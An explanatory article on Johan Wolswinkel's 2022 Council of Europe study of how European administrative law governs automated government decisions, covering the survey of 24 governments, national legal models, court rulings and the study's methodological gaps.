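# Johan Wolswinkel's 2022 comparative study of administrative law and automated government decisions in Europe

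## How the study was commissioned and carried out

The European Committee on Legal Co-operation (CDCJ), a committee of the Council of Europe, commissioned *Draft Comparative Study on Administrative Law and the Use of AI* (2022) from Johan Wolswinkel, professor of administrative law at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Public authorities across Europe use computer systems in taxation, welfare, policing and border control, and some of these systems help to decide individual cases. Administrative law, which governs relations between public authorities and citizens, developed around decisions by human officials. The study compared how European states apply that law, together with any newer legislation, to decisions that authorities make wholly or partly by computer. Twenty-four member states answered a questionnaire for it.

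The Council of Europe is an international organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its CDCJ, a committee of member state representatives, prepares treaties, guidelines and studies on public and private law. In 2018 the committee published *The Administration and You*, a handbook of 21 principles for dealings between individuals and public authorities. Seven are substantive, including lawfulness, equality of treatment, proportionality and transparency. Eight concern procedure, such as the right to be heard, one concerns liability, and five concern reviews and appeals. These general principles bind an authority whatever tools it uses, but the handbook contained almost nothing on automation. Only the principle on privacy and personal data touched on it, by referring to a Council of Europe treaty on automatic data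 processing. The CDCJ wanted to revise the handbook, and Wolswinkel's study was meant to prepare for the revision.

### The commission

The study was planned before Wolswinkel became involved. In November 2020 the CDCJ discussed a concept paper by Kai Härmand of Estonia and decided to update the handbook to take account of AI and simpler algorithmic systems, starting with a comparative study. The activity proposal, appended to the Council of Europe's *95th Meeting of the European Committee on Legal Co-operation* (2021), contained practical questions about which systems states use and why, what the risks are to people's rights, and whether a person has a right to know that an authority is using AI. The proposal was based on the assumption that algorithmic systems contribute to better and more accessible public services, and it included plans for expert help in fields like health care, social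 services, labour and education.

The committee had planned to form a drafting group of its own members, but in February 2021 its Bureau, which steers the work between plenary meetings, preferred outside consultants for the sake of speed. According to the Council of Europe's *Administration and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Secretariat then looked for people who knew both AI and the law of a particular sector, but could not find any for health care, labour or education. It engaged Wolswinkel to begin with administrative proceedings and planned to keep looking for the others. The study was therefore one part of a larger project, which helps explain why it deals with general principles rather than individual sectors.

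Wolswinkel's background suited the task. He studied law and mathematics in Amsterdam, and since November 2018 he has held a chair in "Administrative Law, Market & Data" at Tilburg University. He is also a deputy judge in the administrative court of Rotterdam. His doctoral thesis was about how authorities should allocate licences, subsidies and other rights when suitable candidates outnumber the rights available. By 2020 he had turned to algorithms. A curriculum vitae he supplied to the Dutch Senate lists a January 2020 inaugural lecture, whose title translates as "Arbitrariness or algorithm?", and an article prompted by SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. It also lists a chapter, written with two colleagues, on the influence of Europe-wide principles of good administration in the Netherlands. The study carries a disclaimer that its views are his own and do not necessarily reflect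 those of the Council of Europe or its members.

### What the study means by ADM and AI

Wolswinkel defines automated decision-making (ADM) as decision-making wholly or partly by automated computer systems, and uses "automated" and "algorithmic" as synonyms. Some writers reserve the term "artificial intelligence" (AI) for advanced techniques such as deep learning, in which large neural networks learn patterns from data, while others apply it to any use of computers. Wolswinkel follows the Council of Europe's Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence in defining AI broadly, as computer applications that show "capabilities commonly and currently associated with human intelligence". Both deep learning and decision trees, which lead through a series of questions to an outcome, can qualify. Under this definition, AI decision-making is a subset of ADM.

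A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote in advance, such as a benefit formula from a statute. A learning-based system derives its rules from data, usually by statistical methods, so its makers may not know beforehand how much weight each factor will get.

Systems also differ in whether their output informs an official, who then decides (supportive use), or settles the decision itself (determinative use). Wolswinkel admits that this distinction is somewhat artificial, since an official who lacks time or expertise may simply adopt a supportive system's recommendation, in which case the system determines the result in practice. He keeps the distinction because the law relies on it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects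 on them. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

The commission was about AI, but the study surveyed ADM in general. The main reason was that the handbook hardly mentioned automation of any kind, and a revision confined to AI would have left out simpler systems. General rules on ADM also apply to AI, even if they do not address every problem that a particular AI system creates. A practical reason was that people define AI differently, so the results of a survey of AI alone would have reflected those differences as well as the law.

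### The literature review

The study draws on a short review of legal scholarship and the survey of governments. The review's bibliography has 18 entries, all in English, and Wolswinkel organized the discussion around nine of the handbook's principles. He relies most on three works: Jennifer Cobbe's *Administrative Law and the Machines of Government* (2019), Rebecca Williams's *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* (2021), and Cary Coglianese and David Lehr's *Regulating by Robot* (2017). Cobbe and Williams write mainly about English law, and Coglianese and Lehr mainly about US federal agencies, so several of the doctrines in the review come from the common law.

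Lawfulness takes up the most space. An authority given a power by statute may not be free to pass it on, even though statutes seldom expressly rule out ADM and that silence could be read as the legislature's consent. If a machine produces the decision and no official seriously examines it, the authority has in effect given its power away without formally delegating it. Under Cobbe's demanding test, officials must be able to show that their oversight was meaningful, that they had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that they considered all the relevant data.

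Automation bias makes that test hard to meet. People tend to trust the output of machines, defer to it more readily than to another person's judgement, and review it less thoroughly. If an official approves every recommendation, the files may not show whether the official examined any of them closely. Wolswinkel concludes that the law may need extra guarantees that would let decision-makers demonstrate real involvement. The problem grows when a private company has built the system. Cobbe argues that the authority remains responsible for the quality of the decisions. Yet its officials may be unable to check whether the company's product is accurate, and control over decisions can pass to the company as well as to the system.

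A related doctrine in English law forbids an authority to fetter its discretion. Administrative discretion is the freedom a law gives an authority to choose between outcomes in a particular case, and an authority fetters it by following a policy so rigidly that the facts of the case no longer affect the outcome. Software can have this effect. Cobbe and Williams see the greatest difficulty with machine learning, which may be unfit for decisions that require case-by-case judgement or for policies that must allow exceptions. However, Cobbe observes that administrative law increasingly accepts consistently applied policies, as long as unusual cases can still be treated differently, because consistency makes government more predictable. Wolswinkel grants that ADM could improve consistency, but warns that an authority that cares only about consistency will lose the ability to fit a decision to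 the person.

Under the principles of equality and objectivity, the concern shifts to what learning-based systems learn. These systems identify which factors distinguish one group of people from another, and a factor that predicts well may be legally irrelevant or even forbidden. Old biases in the data may carry over into new decisions. The systems may also be too complex for anyone to understand fully, which is the "black box" problem that Jenna Burrell analysed in 2016. Cobbe adds that machine learning sorts people by shared characteristics, whereas an administrative decision should consider the individual.

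Marion Oswald, in a 2018 article on discretionary power, connects this with an old ground of judicial review, under which an authority exceeds its powers if it acts on irrelevant considerations or ignores relevant ones. Suppose that claimants in one postcode commit benefit fraud more often than others. The correlation may be real and still give no good reason to suspect the next claimant from that postcode, since a correlation between input and output does not establish a cause. A court that took the doctrine seriously could ask which of a system's inputs an official might lawfully have considered. This is one of the more promising ideas in the review, because judges could assess automated systems with a test they already know.

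On proportionality, Williams asks whether automated decision-making is sometimes "a sledgehammer to crack a nut". The principle may require an authority to consider whether a supportive system would do as well as a fully automated one, and to weigh the benefits of automation against a loss of transparency or harm to minorities.

The review distinguishes several layers of transparency. Publishing the source code gives technical transparency, but it doesn't give citizens an explanation they can use, and explaining how a decision came about does not justify it. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, whom Wolswinkel cites here, also separate explaining a model from explaining a decision. For a system that scores subsidy applications, an explanation of the model would give the factors in the score and their general weight, while an explanation of the decision would tell one applicant why her application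 failed, and perhaps which fact made the difference. An authority can disclose a rule-based model quite easily, but with machine learning even that may be difficult. Wolswinkel cites Finck's *Automated Decision-Making and Transparency in Administrative Law* (2020) for the point that openness can concern the data as well as the algorithm. Vendors may also invoke intellectual property to avoid making their code public.

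Much European writing on automated decisions begins with data protection law, but the review argues for a separate inquiry into administrative law. Besides Article 22, the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Council of Europe's amended data protection treaty provides a right to learn the reasoning behind data processing and a right to have one's views considered before a solely automated decision with significant effects. All these rights apply only when personal data is processed. Other automated decisions are governed by the general principles of administrative law.

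The remaining principles concern the citizen who wants to contest a decision. An official who treats a system's output as one factor among several can still hear the person concerned. Full automation seems to remove the hearing, and scholars, including Coglianese and Lehr, debate whether greater accuracy could make up for the loss. Few citizens could investigate a complex system without help. One proposal is for a body of independent statistical experts to provide oversight. Edwards and Veale doubt that more information reduces the citizen's disadvantage at all, and speak of a "transparency fallacy".

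Courts may be no better equipped than citizens. Judges traditionally defer to some degree to the authority whose decision they review, and Wolswinkel cites Coglianese and Lehr on the risk that they will defer even more when they do not understand the automated system. Williams argues that courts should instead review automated decisions more closely. Cobbe points to an obstacle in judicial review procedure, which is usually designed for one decision at a time, whereas a flaw in an automated decision often comes from a design choice that affects thousands of cases.

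### The questionnaire

Wolswinkel turned these topics into 16 questions. He grouped them by branch of the state because he saw the legislature, administration and courts as developing administrative law together. He also added a part on the Council of Europe.

| Part | Questions, in short |
|---|---|
| Legislature | 1. Is there national legislation on ADM in administrative procedures? 2. If so, does it distinguish AI from other algorithmic support? 3. Does legislation explicitly prohibit certain uses? 4. Which topics does it cover? 5. Is new legislation in preparation? |
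| Administration | 6. Which uses of AI by authorities are known? 7. Have authorities adopted policies that bind them in using ADM? 8. How does the state reconcile ADM with administrative discretion? 9. Does collaboration with private parties raise legal issues? |
| Courts | 10. Is there case law on ADM? 11. If so, is there case law on AI? 12. Which principles of good administration play a role in it? 13. What are its main topics? |
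| Council of Europe | 14. Does the European Convention on Human Rights play a role in regulating ADM? 15. Do other Council of Europe instruments play a role in regulating AI? 16. Do legal scholars in the country debate shortcomings of administrative law? |

Eleven of the questions were yes-or-no, with details requested after a yes. Three offered a list of options, drawn largely from the literature: the right to an explanation, human intervention, access to software code, and equality of arms. Only questions 6 and 8 were fully open. Question 6 was also the only one that asked directly which systems authorities use. The 2020 proposal had put that topic first, but the emphasis had since moved from the use of algorithms to the law about them.

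The questionnaire defined AI a little more narrowly than the finished study does, adding that AI systems characteristically act "with some degree of autonomy". This is hard to reconcile with a definition wide enough to include a decision tree. Respondents who were unsure how to classify an application were invited to include it and mention their doubt. Because the use of AI was "only in its infancy", Wolswinkel asked for illustrative material, concrete examples and best practices for the handbook, rather than a detailed inventory of every application and rule.

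The CDCJ discussed a draft and approved the outline of the study at a plenary meeting held by videoconference on 1 December 2021. Members could comment on the questions until 16 December, and replies were due by 31 January 2022, according to the Council of Europe's *97th Meeting of the European Committee on Legal Co-operation* (2021). The questionnaire went out on 22 December, and Wolswinkel took into account every response that arrived before the end of February.

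By then 24 of the then 47 member states had replied. Representatives of justice ministries or similar departments answered, so the replies are governments' accounts of their own law. The tables of answers in the provisional text name 23 states, 17 in the EU and six outside it: Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. The Netherlands, Wolswinkel's own country, sent no report. The United Kingdom is not among the named states either, although much of the literature review draws on English law.

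The provisional text is dated 14 November 2022. The CDCJ considered it at its plenary meeting of 23 to 25 November, which representatives of 40 member states attended, according to the Council of Europe's *Outcome of the 99th plenary meeting of the CDCJ*. The committee approved publication on 24 November, and the Council of Europe's *New report on the interplay between artificial intelligence and administrative law* (2022) announced the study on 14 December.

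## What 24 governments reported

Nine of the 24 governments said their country had legislation on the use of automated decision-making in administrative decisions. They include France, Germany, Latvia, Norway, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. In the other countries, authorities had to apply rules written for all kinds of decisions. Denmark, for example, had no specific provisions and referred to its general statutes on public administration and access to information.

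Rules on AI were even rarer. Only Switzerland answered that its legislation distinguishes AI from other algorithmic support. The only statute Wolswinkel quotes that mentions AI is Portuguese, and it doesn't define the term. Estonia, Finland, Germany, Latvia, Spain and Ukraine were preparing new legislation. Spain planned to set up an AI agency, and Latvia was waiting for the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal.

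The eight governments named above, along with Lithuania's, listed the topics that their legislation covers:

| Topic | Number | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Human intervention | 8 | France, Germany, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway, Portugal, Spain, Switzerland |
| Privacy and personal data | 7 | Germany, Latvia, Norway, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Right to know that an authority uses ADM | 5 | France, Latvia, Portugal, Spain, Switzerland |
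| Non-discrimination | 5 | Latvia, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Explanation of individual decisions | 4 | France, Germany, Portugal, Sweden |
| Access to software code | 3 | France, Lithuania, Switzerland |

Five governments (Belgium, France, Germany, Latvia and Norway) said that their law expressly prohibits some uses of automation. When French courts assess someone's conduct, for instance, they may not base their ruling on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person. The German and Norwegian prohibitions protect administrative discretion.

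### Four legal models

France has the most detailed disclosure rules in the survey. They date from its 2016 Law for a Digital Republic. An authority that bases an individual decision on algorithmic processing must say so in the decision, give the purpose of the processing, and tell the person about the right to ask for the rules behind it. If the person asks, the authority must explain four things in an intelligible form, subject to secrets that the law protects:

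- how far, and in what way, the processing contributed to the decision;
- which data the system processed, and where they came from;
- the parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting, as applied to that person's situation;
- the operations that the system carried out.

The source code is an administrative document that citizens can request. The duty to give notice also covers partly automated decisions, so it is broader than Article 22 GDPR, as the French government explained in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 10* (2018). French law sets further conditions for fully automated decisions. The authority must control the system and its development well enough to explain in detail how the system handled the person's case, and it may not decide an administrative appeal solely by automated processing of personal data. According to Etalab (2020), the French government's open data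 unit, fully automated decisions without the notice have been void since 1 July 2020.

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion. The German wording in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* also excludes cases with a margin of appreciation, which is room to judge whether a broad statutory term fits the facts. Because a legal provision is required, the legislature decides which procedures are suitable, and it has approved few. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, mention broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration as two of the few practical examples.

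They also question using discretion as the dividing line. A statute can dictate the outcome and still depend on a phrase such as "prevailing public interest", which they do not expect an algorithm to apply. Conversely, an authority may have discretion on paper when the facts leave it only one lawful choice, and they report that full automation may then be lawful. Norway similarly replied that its legislation often forbids ADM where a decision calls for discretion, unless the law in reality leaves no room for doubt.

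Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act is much more permissive. Under it, one official may make a decision, several may make it jointly, or it may "be made automatically". The section does not exclude discretionary decisions, and Wolswinkel notes that the Act has no guarantees designed for automation. Automated decisions need only meet the same requirements as any others.

Portugal approached the subject through fundamental rights. Article 9 of its 2021 Charter of Human Rights in the Digital Age says that the use of AI must respect those rights and strike a fair balance between explainability, security, transparency and responsibility. It also calls for processes that prevent prejudice and discrimination. These aims are broad, and without a definition of AI, an authority that uses a decision tree cannot be sure they apply to it. The article's second paragraph is more concrete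 and avoids this problem by referring to algorithms. Authorities must inform people of algorithmic decisions that significantly affect them, and those decisions must be open to appeal and audit.

### A refused benefit under three laws

Suppose a woman applies for a housing benefit, and a program sends her a refusal because her income is above the statutory limit. No official has read the refusal. Article 22 GDPR applies in France, Germany and Sweden because all three are in the EU and the program processes her personal data. The authority must therefore rely on the exception for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

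French law authorises fully automated decisions, subject to safeguards. The refusal must carry the notice, or it is void. If the woman asks for details, the authority must tell her that the program alone decided the outcome, which income figures it used and where they came from, what limit it applied to her, and how it calculated the result. She might discover that the program had counted a one-off payment as monthly income. If she then lodges an administrative appeal, an official must take part in deciding it. Lanna (2026), in *France*, writes that fully automated decisions may not involve sensitive data, which would seem to exclude a disability benefit that depends on medical records.

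The example is close to actual practice, since France's family allowance funds use algorithms to calculate benefits. In a written parliamentary question, *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, Forteza asked the responsible minister about the national fund's implementation of the notice duty.

According to Wolswinkel, a German authority would first need a legal provision that permits full automation of this benefit. It would then have to check whether the statute gives it discretion. A statute that only sets an income limit gives it none, but if the authority may waive the limit in cases of hardship, an official must decide.

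However, German social benefits have their own procedural code, which Wolswinkel does not discuss. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that section 31a of that code permits full automation unless something in the individual case calls for an official to handle it. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the applicant supplies and the program would miss, such as a recent job loss mentioned in a letter. A German authority could therefore automate this refusal more easily than section 35a suggests, although Article 22 would still require suitable safeguards.

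In Sweden, section 28 of the Administrative Procedure Act permits the refusal, and the woman's protection comes from the rest of the Act. According to the Government of Sweden's English translation, *The Administrative Procedure Act* (2017), the authority must normally show her the important material and let her comment before it decides. Its reasons must identify the provisions it applied and the circumstances that were decisive. It must also tell her how to appeal, which she has three weeks to do. The Act does not expressly oblige the authority to say that a program made the decision, so she would have to rely on the GDPR for that information. Wolswinkel leaves open whether the Act's ordinary duties amount to suitable safeguards under Article 22.

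If an official reviews the program's recommendation and genuinely makes the decision, Article 22 and the German conditions for full automation no longer apply, but the French authority must still give notice. If the applicant is a company and the program uses no personal data, the GDPR does not apply, but all three administrative laws still do.

### What authorities do in practice

Governments mostly gave examples from policing, taxation, traffic and border control when asked which AI applications their authorities used, including number plate recognition and face recognition. Germany's examples were mainly chatbots. Estonia had a public website describing the government's AI applications, while some other states had no general overview of their use of automated decision-making.

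Poland and Latvia reported the most instructive limits on automation. Poland's Office for Foreigners uses a system for national and Schengen visas that fully automates only positive decisions, with a person involved in negative ones. This keeps a person involved where a mistake would hurt the applicant, and applicants who get what they asked for seldom need a hearing or an explanation. Automation bias could still undermine the arrangement.

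In Latvia, an authority may impose only the minimum fine when a camera or other technical device recorded the offence, because such equipment reveals little about the circumstances of a violation. A higher fine would require a judgement about the offender that cannot be made from the recording. This rule restricts the severity of the outcome rather than its direction, which is what Polish practice limits.

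Replies about discretion were less specific. Estonia presumed that every discretionary decision is "special and unique", and Lithuania and Sweden referred to the need for human intervention. Spain answered that discretion has the same limits with or without automated decision-making. Switzerland cited its new data protection act, which lets people ask to give their views when an authority makes an automated individual decision about them.

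Eight governments reported that authorities had adopted binding policies on their own use of ADM, although some of the documents they described were only general guidance. The Swiss Federal Council issued seven guidelines on AI in 2020, starting with "putting people first" and including transparency and traceability. Portugal's Administrative Modernization Agency published a guide to responsible AI and was testing a tool for assessing ethical risks. Türkiye, Ukraine and North Macedonia had national AI strategies, but Wolswinkel points out that such strategies generally do not bind the authorities.

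Only four governments (Finland, France, Norway and Poland) saw legal issues in working with private developers. Finland and France mentioned the doctrine that an authority may not hand its powers to a private party without a legal basis. In Norway the problem was still theoretical, because authorities had automated only decisions that involve little discretion. Poland was concerned about copyright, data governance and cybersecurity.

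### What the courts decided

Twenty of the 24 governments reported no case law on ADM. The exceptions were the Czech Republic, France, Lithuania and Portugal. Switzerland answered no to this general question but described a ruling when answering the next one, which was about AI.

The Czech case resembles the housing benefit example. It concerned benefits for people in material need, which the authority had to process with a program prescribed by law. The Supreme Administrative Court held that using the program did not relieve the authority of its duty to give adequate reasons. That duty followed from general principles, among them the prohibition on abusing power and discretion, so no special statute on automation was necessary.

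Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court took a similar approach in 2020. It refused to excuse an authority's breach of mandatory rules of law on the grounds that the decision was automated and that people could contest it only to a very limited degree. In another case, it stressed that an authority must protect the procedural rights of interested parties, including their right to know what actions the authority took. The court has also considered the quality of evidence that automated systems collect, such as aerial photographs.

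The French ruling shows how a special law can narrow a general right to information. A students' union wanted access to the algorithms, and their source code, that process applications on Parcoursup, the national platform for higher education admissions. On 12 June 2019 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ruled that student unions had no such right. It held that a separate law on student admissions displaced the general disclosure rules. That law entitled individual applicants to ask about the criteria and procedures in their own case and the educational reasons for the decision.

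The Portuguese court cases mainly concerned the tax authority's computer systems. Some were about whether automatic seizures of assets respected legal limits and proportionality. Others involved standard justifications that did not fit the taxpayer's circumstances, or data entry errors that the authority had trouble correcting. A simple program without machine learning can cause all of these problems.

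The Swiss case concerned whether recordings from a cantonal police system for vehicle searches and traffic monitoring could be used. The system combined its recordings with other files and could compare large sets of data in a fraction of a second. On 11 October 2019 the Federal Court found that making and storing the recordings interfered with privacy, and that the canton lacked a sufficiently precise legal basis for it. The court therefore allowed the appeal. It relied on the Federal Constitution, which protects privacy and requires a legal basis for any restriction of a fundamental right.

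France also reported a ruling related to AI, about DataJust, a Ministry of Justice project to develop an algorithm from court decisions on compensation for personal injury. The Council of State upheld the decree behind the project on 30 December 2021, partly because the decree only authorised collecting data to develop the algorithm. The experiment belonged to private law, and the ministry later abandoned it. Neither of the two AI rulings was about an authority using AI to decide an individual's application.

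Human intervention was the most common topic in the legislation but was not a separate topic in the reported case law. The courts concentrated on reasons, privacy and the legality of the systems.

### The role of the Human Rights Convention

Fourteen governments said that the European Convention on Human Rights plays a role in regulating automated decision-making, seven said that it does not, and three gave no answer. Those that answered yes mostly cited Article 6 on fair trial, Article 8 on private and family life, and Article 14 on discrimination. Norway added that Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, could become relevant if automation makes it harder to get an explanation or a correction from a competent authority. Germany, Latvia, Poland and Portugal noted that the Convention applies to all administrative action. On that reasoning, it also binds authorities in the seven states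 that answered no, which probably meant that the Convention had not yet influenced their domestic rules on automation.

Eleven governments called other Council of Europe instruments relevant, and eleven did not. Most of the positive answers referred to the data protection convention. Eleven governments knew of a debate among their legal scholars about shortcomings in administrative law, and ten did not. In Norway, scholars discussed whether automated decision-making needs a separate legal basis in administrative legislation. Some in Sweden considered the legal framework too demanding, and scholars in Switzerland debated whether to adapt existing laws one by one or pass a single AI law.

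### Wolswinkel's reading of the results

Wolswinkel concludes that the regulation of AI in administrative decisions is even less developed than its use. One explanation he offers is that administrative law focuses on the final decision and the official authorised to make it, so a system that only supports the official can go unnoticed. This is plausible, and it means the small number of laws and rulings is a poor guide to how much authorities use such systems.

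Wolswinkel found hardly any dedicated AI law, and several countries questioned whether they needed it. Data protection law was dominant, mainly through Article 22 GDPR and similar provisions outside the EU. He also sees a growing role for administrative procedure acts and similar codes, as in France, Germany and Sweden, because their rules apply even when no personal data is used. When both sets of rules cover the same decision, they need to be coordinated, as in the German benefit example.

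France and Portugal had both specific legislation and court rulings on automated decision-making. Czech and Lithuanian courts had also ruled on it, though neither country had a general law on the subject.

Wolswinkel distinguishes three legal approaches. The first relies on general principles, which let courts act without waiting for the legislature. He is unsure whether these are enough, because they may protect citizens too little and authorities may struggle to work out what they mean for a particular system. The second uses tailored rules, such as human involvement in adverse decisions or a ceiling on automated fines. These are easier to follow but cover only the situations their drafters had in mind. The third is a charter of digital rights, whose legal force can be disputed. Portugal enacted its charter as a statute, while Spain's is a non-binding guide for future legislation and policy.

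## What the survey can and cannot show

Only about half of the Council of Europe's members replied, and Wolswinkel acknowledges that his study misses developments in the others. He also doubts that the ministries that replied knew of every development in their own countries. Automated systems often start in a municipality or a single agency, and a justice ministry may not hear of them.

Spain supports the second doubt. The study describes Spanish regulation of ADM as sector-specific, but Article 41 of Law 40/2015 defines automated administrative action for the whole public sector, as any act a public body performs entirely by electronic means with no official directly involved. *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) also describes regional laws. Galicia's encourages public bodies to use algorithms,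 while Aragon's prohibits automated acts that depend on subjective criteria. None of these provisions appears in the study. The ministry may have left them out, or Wolswinkel may have, since he reported selected answers rather than the full replies.

### Rulings from states that did not take part

The Netherlands sent no report, so Wolswinkel himself added one Dutch judgment, on SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie). This system let Dutch authorities combine their files on people and flag those worth investigating for benefit fraud. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court said that a state that adopts new technology has a "special responsibility" to weigh its benefits against the intrusion into private life. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators,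 so neither the court nor the people affected could check how SyRI selected anyone.

Nothing indicated that SyRI used deep learning. But the legislation allowed it, along with data mining and risk profiles, and that possibility led the court to examine the system more critically. Wolswinkel cites the case to illustrate that public authorities' use of AI was at an early stage. The case is more relevant to two other results of the survey. Seven governments had answered that the Convention plays no role in regulating ADM, but here a national court used it against domestic legislation on ADM. SyRI also only produced leads for investigators and made no decisions about benefits, and this kind of supporting role easily goes unnoticed in administrative law.

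Italy is not among the named respondents either, although its highest administrative court, the Council of State, had ruled on algorithms twice in 2019. Ferrari Zumbini (2026) summarises the dispute in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies*. Under a 2015 recruitment law, an algorithm assigned teachers to schools based on their rank and preferences. Some highly ranked teachers ended up far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got their first choice. The Council of State did not object to algorithms in principle, but it annulled the assignments because the authority had not made the software's criteria public and nobody had meaningfully supervised the process during or after the decision.

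Human intervention was not a separate topic in the case law that governments reported, but in Italy it was one of the grounds on which the authority lost. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands also had relevant rulings, on facial recognition by the police and on software for environmental permits. The finding that 20 of 24 governments had no case law therefore depends partly on which governments replied.

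### Counts that do not match

The tables in the provisional text name only 23 states and leave one row blank, and several of their totals differ from those in the text:

| Subject of the question | Count in the text | Count of named states in the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation on ADM | 9 yes | 8 yes |
| Case law on ADM | 20 no | 19 no |
| Role of the Human Rights Convention | 14 yes, 7 no | 13 yes, 7 no |
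| Role of other Council of Europe instruments | 11 yes, 11 no | 9 yes, 12 no |
| Debate among legal scholars | 11 yes, 10 no | 11 yes, 9 no |

On four of the five subjects, the text includes exactly one more answer than the tables. Most likely, a 24th reply was counted in the text but left out of the tables. A missing reply cannot explain the figures on other Council of Europe instruments, where the tables contain more negative answers than the text, so at least one named state's answer must also differ between the two. The Council of Europe still gave the number of replies as 24 when it announced the published version in December 2022, which supports the total but does not identify the missing state.

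Some countries' answers seem inconsistent. Switzerland reported no case law on ADM but did report case law on AI, and these answers conflict if AI decision-making is a subset of ADM. Perhaps the Swiss official regarded the police system for tracking vehicles as AI but not as decision-making. Belgium said it had no legislation on ADM but also said its legislation expressly prohibits some uses of it. Lithuania said it had no legislation on ADM, yet listed human intervention and access to software code as topics its legislation covers.

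These answers suggest that governments disagreed about what counts as legislation on ADM. Sweden answered yes because of a few words in its procedure act. This disagreement matters more than whether the true total is eight or nine, because a stricter or looser reading of the question could change several states' answers.

The question about scholarly debate had a different weakness, since ministries had to describe what academics were discussing. France reported no particular debate about gaps in administrative law. Yet in 2019 the French association for research in administrative law had published a volume, which Ferrari Zumbini cites, on the challenge digital technology poses to the field.

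### Illustrations rather than a census

Wolswinkel had a good answer to much of this criticism. He told respondents that he wanted examples for a handbook, and he calls the resulting picture "general (but somewhat incomplete)". An example from one state is still useful if 23 others did something else. People drafting rules can use the French duty to explain an algorithm's role, the Latvian limit on automated fines and the Czech ruling on reasons, whatever the correct totals are. One or two countries are also enough to show that courts can act without special legislation.

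The survey does not support statements about Europe as a whole. A share such as nine out of 24 cannot be applied to the member states that did not reply, because their governments may have had reasons connected with the subject for not replying. The conclusion that regulation lags behind use is weaker still, because the survey did not measure use. The finding that hardly any state had a dedicated AI law is better supported, because later research using other methods reached much the same result.

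### Registers, impact assessments and Canada's directive

None of the 16 questions covered algorithm registers or impact assessments. This gap is odd because Wolswinkel concludes that individuals may be poorly equipped to challenge complex systems and that other forms of accountability might be needed besides individual rights. Registers and impact assessments are two obvious candidates, but most of the options in the questionnaire were rights that a person exercises after an authority has used a system on them. Estonia's public website on AI applications and Portugal's risk assessment tool came up only because those governments mentioned them in answer to broader questions.

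A register is a public list of the algorithms that an authority uses, with a description of each. Journalists, researchers and citizens can use it to find out about a system before it produces a decision they want to contest. The Dutch government launched a national register on 21 December 2022, a week after the study's release. Authorities supplied the entries themselves and at first had no general legal duty to do so. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that only about 5 per cent of the AI systems it had counted in central government were in the register. A system's absence from the register is therefore weak evidence that authorities don't use it.

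Registers can also provide facts that a survey of legislation cannot. Ferrari Zumbini reports that, according to an inventory of federal AI uses in the United States and an earlier official study, agencies built about half of the systems and vendors supplied the rest. The 2022 questionnaire asked whether work with private companies raised legal issues, but not how often authorities relied on those companies.

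An impact assessment is a structured review of a system's likely effects before an authority starts using it. The European Law Institute, an academic body, published model rules for such reviews in 2022 (Infantino and Bussani, *The Law of the Algorithmic State in Central and Eastern Europe*, 2025). In the British facial recognition case, the Court of Appeal held in August 2020 that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because the force's data protection impact assessment was deficient. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

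Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued by the Treasury Board in 2019, makes impact assessment a general duty for federal departments. A department must complete a questionnaire about a system before using it and publish the result. The score places the system at one of four impact levels. Safeguards become stricter as the level rises, and at the two highest levels a person must make the final decision.

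The Canadian immigration department has published an assessment of software that sorts visitor visa applications. The software can find that a straightforward applicant meets the eligibility criteria, but it cannot refuse anyone, and an officer still decides whether to admit the person. Poland's visa system works similarly. The survey could not have included Canada, which is not a member of the Council of Europe, but it would have been easy to add a question about whether member states impose duties like those in the Canadian Treasury Board's directive.

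### Later comparisons with a different design

Two sets of academic studies have since covered some of the same topics. Both come from an Italian research project on automated administrative decisions and relied on scholars rather than ministries for information.

The first appeared in 2025 as a special issue of the *Italian Journal of Public Law* on twelve countries in Central and Eastern Europe. All but Albania, Romania and Serbia are among the 23 states named in the 2022 tables. National authors described legislation, administrative practice and any litigation in papers they presented at a conference in Trieste in September 2024. They also had to say whether their law treats an algorithm's code as an administrative document, an issue the 2022 survey covered only in terms of access to software code.

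Ferrari Zumbini and Conticelli (2025) compare the results in *The Law of the Algorithmic State in Central and Eastern Europe*. Their overall findings resemble those of the 2022 survey. Most of the countries had strategies and policies but no comprehensive legal framework, and litigation was rare, but their findings on individual countries differ from the survey's. Lithuania had been adding automated administrative orders to its Code of Administrative Offences since 2018, and its public bodies relied heavily on automation in taxation. Its "no" in 2022 therefore looks like a mistake or a very narrow reading of the question.

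Croatia also answered no, although it had amended its procedure act in 2021 to accommodate automation. The amendment let authorities authenticate decisions with an electronic seal, so a ministry could reasonably have seen it as a rule about signatures. Ferrari Zumbini and Conticelli also report legal challenges to automated decisions in Latvia and Poland, though neither country had reported case law in 2022. Some of those challenges may have come later.

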